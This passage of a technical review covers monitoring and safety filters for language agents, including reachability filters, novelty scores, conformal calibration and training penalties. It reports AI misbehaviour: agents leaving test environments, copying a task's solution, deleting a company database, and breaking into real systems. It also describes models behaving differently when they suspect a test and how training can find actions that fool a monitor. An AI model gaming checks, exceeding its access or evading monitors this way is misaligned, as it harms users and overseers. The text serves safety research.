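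The models' instructions didn't mention the box or the goal, so the result shows that they don't avoid irreversible moves by default, not that they ignore requests to avoid them. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on other puzzles and tried several remedies for reward hacking, but they didn't try a penalty on side effects.

Overman and Bayati did test a relative of AUP. They replace each Qᵢ with an overseer, which can be any function that scores an action, such as a smaller language model. The agent's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for its action and their scores for a safe default. After every action, the method adjusts the strength of the penalty:

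$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of violations and η is the step size. With a target of 5%, one violation raises λ by 0.95η and each safe action lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation.

On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions, this method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward, and the violation rate came close to the target. On a modified set of real software bugs, weaker overseers also restrained a stronger model that the researchers had set up to misbehave.

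These results support comparing actions with a safe default, but they offer little evidence about preserving options, because the overseers don't have to estimate what the agent could still do after acting. The guarantee also concerns a long-run average, and a 5% violation rate is reassuring for small mistakes but not for irreversible deletions. It also depends on observing each violation.

### Measuring an agent's influence

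Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect which states come next. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define it as

$$\mathcal E=\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a)}{P(s^+\mid s)}\right]$$

where s⁺ is a state some random number of steps ahead, with later steps less likely. If an agent picks at random between two commands that lead to different states, its empowerment is 1 bit. If both commands lead to the same error message, it is 0. It is also 0 if the agent always gives the same command, even a destructive one, because the action then adds no information about the future.

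The EELMA estimator works on embeddings of the observations and actions. It trains one scoring function to pick out the true future observation from those of other runs, given the current observation and action, and a second to do the same given only the current observation. The difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm in the formula.

In a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values obtained by counting. When the researchers described the same states in varying words, counting had an average error of 0.30 bits in the grid world and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. In these small environments, embeddings handled variation in wording that exact matching could not.

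The test most relevant to safety required an agent to find a username and password on a hidden page of a simulated website and log in as an administrator. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones, so a monitor could detect that the agent had gained access without anyone defining "logging in" beforehand. True empowerment can't be negative, so the average for invalid credentials is too low by at least 0.09 bits.

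However, high scores can be misleading. One model left the simulated version of Reddit for real websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its score without helping its task. In a customer-service test, small models scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. Leaving the test environment is worth detecting for safety, but the error messages are just noise. Song and colleagues also measure the agent's influence, not that of the people who depend on it. After the colleague's branch is gone, the agent may have as many options as before.

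### Keeping failures out of reach

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes whether an agent can still avoid failure. In the notation of Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\;\max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

The function h gives the safety margin of the current state and is negative in a failure state. For a robot, it could be the distance to an obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed. The function f gives the next state after action a. The maximum picks the action with the safest future, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way, so a good outcome later can't compensate for a failure. If V(s) is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does.

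Suppose h is 1 while the colleague's work exists and −1 once it is lost. The agent schedules a cleanup job that will delete the branch. While the job is in the queue, the agent can still cancel it, so V is 1. Once the job is running, the agent can't stop it. At that point h is still 1, but the next state has a value of −1, so V = min(1, −1) = −1. A safety filter checks the value of the next state before each action. Waiting here leads to a value of −1, so the filter would cancel the job while it is still in the queue. A check on h alone would detect the problem only after the work was lost.

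A Markov chain over predicates gives the probability of harm based on what the agent is likely to do, while V in this equation describes the best the agent could do. An agent likely to destroy the branch can still be in a state with a positive V if it has a safe alternative.

The equation can have several solutions, so researchers usually learn V with a discount factor γ:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{h(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

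Discounting makes the solution unique but gives distant losses less weight. If h is 1 until an unavoidable loss k steps away, then V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, V is positive when the loss is at least 69 steps away, so a filter with a threshold of zero would treat the state as safe even though the loss is certain. This is a serious error for an agent that works for hundreds of steps.

### A value function over hidden states

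Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply this approach to offensive text in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. The state is the latest token's hidden state at the model's twentieth layer. An existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus that probability, so the failure set contains any text with an estimated probability above 0.5.

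For training data, the researchers had each model answer prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests. They trained a small neural network to predict the lowest margin in the rest of the answer, using the discounted equation with γ = 0.99 but without the maximum over actions. They assume the model always writes its most likely next token, which leaves only one possible continuation. A negative value therefore means the network predicts that the model will write something offensive if nobody intervenes, but other token choices might still avoid it. They also trained a simpler version of the network to predict only whether the finished answer would be offensive.

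The same network can steer the model. If the value is at or below a threshold, the program tries random changes to the hidden state, up to a fixed size, and keeps the one that gives the highest value. Otherwise, it leaves the hidden state unchanged.

The researchers tested five models on new BeaverTails prompts and two other datasets, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. For Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98.5% of offensive answers and correctly passed 75.0% of the others. It typically warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead. On BeaverTails, 14% of this model's answers were offensive, and at that rate about three in five alarms would be false.

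The table's first three columns give the percentage of originally offensive answers that steering made inoffensive. SAP keeps hidden states inside a region learned from safe answers, and RE-Control changes them to raise a different learned value. The last two columns give the percentage of inoffensive answers across all prompts, before and after steering with Karnik and Bansal's method.

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | Karnik and Bansal | All prompts, before | All prompts, after |
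|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7 | 33.4 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| Llama2-7b | 19.0 | 48.4 | 73.1 | 90.1 | 95.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6 | 38.0 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 96.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9 | 16.9 | 54.0 | 96.1 | 97.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3 | 40.4 | 67.4 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Steering clearly beat both alternatives. For gpt-oss-20b, fixing 67.4% of the offensive answers should have raised the overall figure to about 99.4%, but it was only 98.3%. Steering probably also made some harmless answers offensive, though the overall figures come from a single training run.

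The same classifier defined the failure set and judged the results, so an answer could pass by confusing the classifier. In one example, steering replaced a disturbing question about sexual violence with an inoffensive but nonsensical one that asks the reader to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The researchers also chose the steering settings using the BeaverTails test set, so the results on that set may be better than they would be on new prompts.

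### From harmful text to harmful effects

A classifier can detect an offensive sentence from the words that make it harmful, but a deletion is harmful because of its effect on the environment state. A value function computed from the model's hidden states therefore can't determine whether a server has a backup if the agent never checked.

Tool results also make the next state uncertain. Averaging over the possible results can make a risky action look safe. For example, if an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 10% chance of leading to −1, the average is 0.8. Assuming the worst result instead may keep the agent from ever acting, because a network failure could always hide whether a command worked.

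An agent's response to uncertainty can add to the harm. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a 2026 study by Li of episodes where the first attempt at a command that changes stored data was still pending or the request had arrived twice. Leading agents repeated the command in 56% to 74% of these episodes. Repeating a payment or a deletion may itself cause the failure.

Steering is harder to transfer to language agents than monitoring. A program can change a hidden state before the model writes the next token, but it can't change a command that has already run. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) therefore trains language agents to detect states from which a violation is unavoidable and to take corrective actions that lead back to safety. Recovery is only possible if the warning comes before the violation becomes unavoidable. Training on the outcomes of several steps requires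 an environment where those outcomes are visible and the agent can safely cause some failures.

Even then, somebody has to define failure. Tabbara and colleagues let users of a simulated robot describe it in words, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". Their filter, which used camera images, reduced collisions with forbidden objects from 76% to 46% of runs in a block-moving task, but success also fell from 100% to 40%. In a separate test, collisions rose from 26% to 52% when the forbidden object was new to the filter.

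The researchers trained this filter on exact distances from the simulator because models that read images weren't reliable enough to judge failures. They asked eleven such models whether a robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The most accurate model overall detected only 56.4% of failures, and several reported almost none. The models were judging images, so these results don't directly measure how well a language model would judge a terminal session.

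### Outside the training data

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) compute V inside a world model, which compresses camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how each action will change them. A second network learns from labelled images which of these lists represent failures. In a simple driving simulator, where the exact answer is known, the resulting filter classified 97.6% of states correctly. On a real robot arm, it reduced the share of runs that spilled sweets from an open bag by 63.6%.

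Any safety assurance covers only the world as the model represents it. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the driving data, the filter labeled a state unsafe whenever only a right turn could prevent a crash. This mistake is inconvenient, but it is on the side of caution.

Missing data can also make a filter too optimistic. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data that never showed a car entering a forbidden area. The model then predicted that a car in that area would jump to a safe place.

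Their remedy is to treat unreliable predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next state and measure their disagreement u. The new margin is

$$\tilde h=\min\big\{h,\;\kappa(\varepsilon-u)\big\}$$

where ε is the highest disagreement allowed and κ sets the scale. A state now counts as a failure if h is negative or the disagreement is above ε, and the Hamilton-Jacobi equation makes the robot avoid actions that lead there. This puts a novelty limit inside a reachability constraint.

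In a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a standard filter and 20% with the uncertainty limit. Compared with the standard filter, the uncertainty limit raised the share of overridden actions from 7% to 38%, but the rate of safe success still rose slightly, from 68% to 72%.

In the driving simulator, a filter based on disagreement recognised 95% of unsafe states. A filter based on the density of predicted states recognised only 56%, or 87% when the density included the action. The world model tends to predict familiar-looking states even in strange situations, so a filter that uses only the predicted state can miss the problem.

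The statistical guarantee in this work limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't ensure that the filter will detect every unfamiliar danger, and Seo and colleagues warn that a familiar prediction can still be wrong. A language agent could easily face this problem. If deleting a branch had no visible side effects in any training run, all the networks might predict none, even in a repository where the deletion shuts down a website.

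### Predicting the next state of a text

A similar filter for language agents would need a world model for text. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues built one for nine planning puzzles, such as carrying cars on a ferry or delivering parcels, in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026). A language model turns descriptions of the current state and an action into embeddings. A small network then predicts the next state's embedding, and the program returns the closest real state from a list of candidates.

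The table shows how often it returned exactly the right state, in puzzles that it had seen during training.

| Candidates | Ferry | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.0% | 96.3% |
| 2,048 | 90.9% | 70.1% |
| All observed states | 35.2% of 46,205 | 32.6% of 13,373 |

The percentages in the last row are success rates, each followed by the size of the candidate list. The success rate falls to about a third as the list grows from 128 states to all observed states. The correct state was still among the top five in 86.9% and 74.9% of cases. A filter could check all five and assume the least safe one is correct, but it would then block some safe actions.

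New puzzles were much harder. With 128 candidates, exact accuracy averaged 21.4% across three puzzle types. For puzzle types it had never seen, the network ranked the correct state in the top five only 6.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% by chance.

Shlomi and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the embeddings. With one embedding model, consecutive states had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to 0.999, because an action changes only a few facts in a long description. Listing the same facts in a different order moved the embedding 1.13 times as far as an action did. Counts of short character sequences doubled exact accuracy on new puzzles, to 41.9%, but the state descriptions in these puzzles all follow the same templates, which favours such counts.

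Errors also build up when the network predicts several steps ahead. In the ferry puzzle, accuracy was 94.2% when the program replaced each prediction with the nearest real state before continuing, but 68.3% when it used the raw predictions. A coding agent in a new repository can't make this correction because it has no list of real states.

On new puzzles, when the correct state wasn't among the program's top five choices, its first choice usually differed from the correct state by only one to three facts. That may be close enough for a planner that can check its work and try again. But if the program is wrong about whether a backup exists, the filter could give a positive value to an irreversible deletion.

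## Setting a limit on novelty in long runs

A novelty limit can work without predicting what a command will do, because it needs only a number for how unusual the current step is, such as the elliptical score or the disagreement between several world models. To turn that number into a rule, a designer must choose reference data, a threshold and a response.

The reference data define what is familiar, so they should come from runs that somebody trusts. Success alone is a weak test of whether to trust a run. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labelled 31,264 real runs of the agent OpenClaw and found faults in 9.3% of those that had passed their task's test. The faults included ignored errors and writing to outside systems without enough checking. If the coding agent fixes the rounding error and also deletes the colleague's branch, the test still passes, and reference data drawn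 from successful runs would include the deletion as familiar behaviour.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes monitoring as a trigger for automated safeguards or human review. Stopping the agent loses the rest of the task, and asking a person takes that person's time. Re-prompting the agent is less disruptive, and in the household tests it preserved far more completed tasks than halting at the same threshold. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the step before the error and trying again, though this can't restore a branch that the server no longer has. A designer can also use the score as a penalty in training, which changes the policy instead of interrupting it.

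### How false alarms add up

Suppose each ordinary step has a probability f of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a run of 200 steps has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the chance at 5% per run, the designer has to lower the rate per step to about 0.026%, or one step in 3,900.

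| Steps in a run | Chance of a false alarm at 1% per step | Rate per step for 5% per run | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.26% | 390 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.026% | 3,900 |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0026% | 39,000 |

Steps in a real run are not independent. An unfamiliar repository can make every step look unusual, which concentrates the alarms in a few runs. In the extreme case, 1% of runs raise an alarm at every step and the rest never do, so the alarm rate is 1% both per step and per run. But even with dependence, the rate per run can't exceed the sum of the rates per step. A rate of 0.025% per step therefore keeps the alarm rate for a 200-step run at or below 5%, though it may be much stricter than necessary.

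Longer tasks make this harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a new set of harder tasks used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, public models complete about half of those that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures measure human working time, not agent steps. But if runs grew at the same rate, they would be ten times as long after a year, and a threshold that once gave false alarms in 5% of runs would give them in 40%.

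### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold without assuming anything about the shape of the score's distribution. The designer scores n trusted examples that played no part in building the reference, sorts the scores, and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold:

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the new example is comparable to the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

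The lowest rate that n calibration examples can guarantee is 1/(n+1), because the data don't support a threshold above the highest calibration score. A rate of 0.026% per step therefore needs roughly 3,900 examples. With only that many, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one unusual step can raise it a lot.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 3,900 independent examples, the true false-alarm rate has a 13.5% chance of being more than twice the target. The designer would need about 11,700 examples to be 95% sure of meeting the target. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a score that misses every harmful action can still satisfy it.

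"Comparable" here means what statisticians call exchangeable: shuffling the calibration examples and the new one must leave their joint probability unchanged. Steps from the same run usually break this condition. At 200 steps per run, 3,900 steps come from about 20 runs, and if the repository largely determines the scores, they are closer to 20 examples than to 3,900. Taking one random step from each run would solve the problem but require 3,900 runs.

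A better solution is to calibrate on whole runs, using each run's highest score as a single example. Nineteen runs are then enough for a rate of 5% per run, since 1/(19+1) = 5%, and dependence between steps no longer matters. The runs still have to be comparable. A threshold from 200-step runs is too low for 2,000-step runs, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score. If users start asking for database migrations instead of bug fixes, the old runs are no longer comparable to the new ones. A model update can suddenly cause the same problem, since a change in its phrasing may shift the score of every step.

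### Trajectory Guard and what it detects

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal plans, each consisting of a task and a list of steps. One part of the network reads embeddings of the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers, from which another part reconstructs the steps. A third part compresses the task into 128 numbers as well. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

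$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The contrastive error is low when a task is closer to its own plan than to other plans. The reconstruction error is low when the network can rebuild the plan's steps, which should be harder if their order or content is unusual. Checking a plan takes 32 milliseconds on a GPU, compared with at least 557 milliseconds for the language models that Advani tried as judges.

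Advani measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). On synthetic anomalies, F1 was 0.88 for plans from enterprise customer service and 0.94 for lists of tool calls. Standard anomaly detectors run on averaged step embeddings scored at most 0.69, because averaging dilutes the bad steps.

GPT-5 created the synthetic anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal plans. When a customer wants to check roaming charges and upgrade a phone, the altered plan also searches for new applications and checks for tower maintenance. Another altered plan closes a music app and opens podcasts. Some inserted steps were dangerous, such as deleting a file at a risky path, but the ones in these two examples are only irrelevant. Advani also used anomalies from the same process to choose the threshold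 with the best F1, so the threshold doesn't come from trusted data alone.

The precision and recall figures imply that the detector flagged about 5% of normal plans. Precision was still 0.94 because nearly half of the synthetic test plans were anomalous. If only 1% of plans were anomalous, about one alarm in six would be correct.

On external logs, the detector's recall was 0.86 for a security benchmark and 0.92 for failures of multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal runs, so these tests don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 1.00. One of the language-model judges scored 1.00 on the multi-agent failures, but its results on synthetic data imply that it flagged about 23% of normal plans.

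Even among these short plans, F1 fell from 0.96 for those with two to five steps to 0.87 for those with eleven or more. Advani attributes the drop to compressing every plan into 128 numbers. A run of 200 steps is far longer than the plans in these tests.

### A threshold from successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, come closer to the conformal rule. Their agent served simulated airline and retail customers, and a program judged success from the final state of the database. They recorded the model's hidden state h just before each action and measured its distance from the successful runs:

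$$z_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left\lVert\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each of the d numbers in the hidden state, taken over the successful runs. A run's score is its highest z, and the threshold is set so that 10% of successful runs exceed it. The method uses no labelled failures.

In a test with 660 runs, a failed run scored higher than a successful one 78.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Transcript length alone gave 64.0%, and a text embedding gave 55.1%. Controlling for length lowered the 78.7% to 67.9%, so length explains part of the result. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a quarter of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% of alarms would be correct if 1% of runs failed.

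Most of these failures were not harmful. Only 66 of the 596 failed runs contained an action that made the goal impossible to reach. In the others, the agent usually gave up. The results show that distance from successful runs can reveal failure, but they provide little evidence about destructive actions.

### Unfamiliar tasks and agents

*TrajAD* tested a trained detector on a kind of task it had never seen. The detector was a language model fine-tuned on normal runs and runs with inserted errors, leaving out all tasks in simulated physical environments. On those tasks, its F1 was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a detector trained on them. But it found the exact faulty step in only 38% of cases, compared with 53% for the other detector, which matters if the response is to go back to that step. The same procedure created the errors in every domain, so the detector had already seen these types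 of error in training.

*OpenClawBench* used real runs, which were harder for detectors without special training. These detectors flagged between 42% and 50% of runs, although only 14.8% were labeled as anomalies. A fine-tuned detector flagged 18.2% of runs and caught 81% of the anomalies. It kept its advantage on runs from a model left out of training, but those runs came from the same collection of tasks, so the test didn't show whether the detector would work on other tasks.

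Other results are less encouraging. Zenity Labs, the research group of a security vendor, trained classifiers on a model's hidden states to predict whether it would continue a harmful answer or correct itself. When classifiers trained on one type of advice (medical, legal or security) were tested on another, they lost their advantage in five of six pairings. The topic could be predicted almost perfectly from the hidden states, so the classifiers may have learned mostly to recognize topics. The experiment used advice rather than agent runs, but a novelty score based on the same hidden states could just as easily respond to a new topic.

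Even changing the agent's conversation partner can make a score less reliable. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer, their text embedding's success at ranking runs fell from 80.5% to 54.7%, while their hidden-state score's success rose from 78.1% to 81.0%. But they warn that the reference for the hidden-state score does not carry over to a different agent, so each deployment needs its own calibration and periodic checks.

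### Novel work and routine harm

Better calibration can't make novelty a measure of harm, because useful work on new problems is also novel. If the coding agent's reference runs are all in Python, its first project in Rust may score high on novelty at every step without endangering anything. A strict limit would confine the agent to work that a trusted agent has already done, where there is often the least to gain.

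Harmful actions can also look routine. One agent used an ordinary git command to copy its task's official solution. Zenity Labs describes another that deleted the entire database of the company PocketOS while trying to fix mismatched credentials during a routine task. Naagarajan and Streif's score was also much weaker on failures where no tool had returned an error, ranking them above successes only 62.4% of the time.

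Defenders of novelty limits can reply that a score doesn't have to identify harm if it only selects runs for review. The arithmetic supports this. If p is the share of harmful runs, r the share of them that the monitor flags and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

Naagarajan and Streif's precision figures imply that r was about 63% when f was 10%. If 100 of 10,000 runs fail, the monitor sends 1,053 runs to a reviewer, of which 63 are failures. Reviewing the same number of runs chosen at random would find about 11. Because of this improvement, they recommend using the score to rank runs for people to check. But the monitor misses the other 37 failures, and reviewers have to stay alert through 990 false alarms.

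Two-stage review can work at a very large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It probably helped that the first filter looked for something specific rather than for novelty. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because that transcript was not among them, so no later review could have caught it.

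Review after a run also comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, such as deleting a branch, so the agent has to wait for an answer before it takes one. Checking novelty only at steps that could destroy something can make this practical. If a 200-step run contains five such steps, a false-alarm rate of 5% per run allows about 1% at each of them, compared with 0.026% per step if every step is checked. This requires a predicate that identifies destructive steps, and it does not detect harm at any other step.

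### Training against the score

Using the score as a training penalty creates a different problem. Training searches for behaviour with a high reward and a low penalty, and the penalty can be low either because the behaviour is familiar or because the score is wrong. Training therefore tends to find unfamiliar behaviour that the score wrongly rates as familiar.

Suppose a harmful action's true score is three standard deviations above the monitor's threshold, and the monitor's score for each way of carrying it out has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. A single attempt has a 0.13% chance, or about 1 in 740, of scoring below the threshold. If training tries 1,000 variants, the chance that at least one does is 74%. If that variant also earns more reward, training makes it more common, so a monitor that at first missed 1 attempt in 740 could end up missing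 nearly all of them.

An agent trained to keep its elliptical score low could exploit the embeddings in many ways. It could describe a deletion in the words of a routine cleanup, or combine familiar actions in a harmful way that still gets a low score. Conformal calibration doesn't help, because its guarantee applies to runs comparable to the trusted ones, and training has selected these runs for their low scores.

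Updating the estimator during training can close some gaps. ORPO updates it every round, so the penalty can adapt as the policy's behaviour changes, but its policies still reached some states that the base policy never visits. A designer can also keep a second, different score out of training and use it only for monitoring. The agent will be less able to exploit this score's errors if they differ from those of the first. But if developers repeatedly discard models that the second score flags and release one that passes, they are also selecting for models whose problems it misses, though more slowly than if it were used in training.

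### When tests differ from real work

Tests are a convenient source of reference data because their outcomes are easy to check, but a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the fuller technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

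A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for the same model, internal signs of treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. But cheema notes that Anthropic says little about what the model would have chosen otherwise.

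If a model is more careful in tests than in real use, its behaviour in real use may look novel, and the monitor will at least raise an alarm. It is more dangerous when harmful behaviour looks familiar. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Breaking into systems was a normal part of these tests, so a monitor with such runs in its reference data would treat an intrusion as familiar, whether the target was a simulated server or a real company's.

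Reference data from real work would match deployment better, but nobody has checked most of those runs. Some failures in the data may be tolerable, since Naagarajan and Streif found that their score remained useful when unlabelled failures made up about 30% of the calibration runs. But those failures were mostly agents giving up. A rare deletion poses a different risk, because under a nearest-neighbour score a single unnoticed deletion in the reference data can make the next one look familiar.
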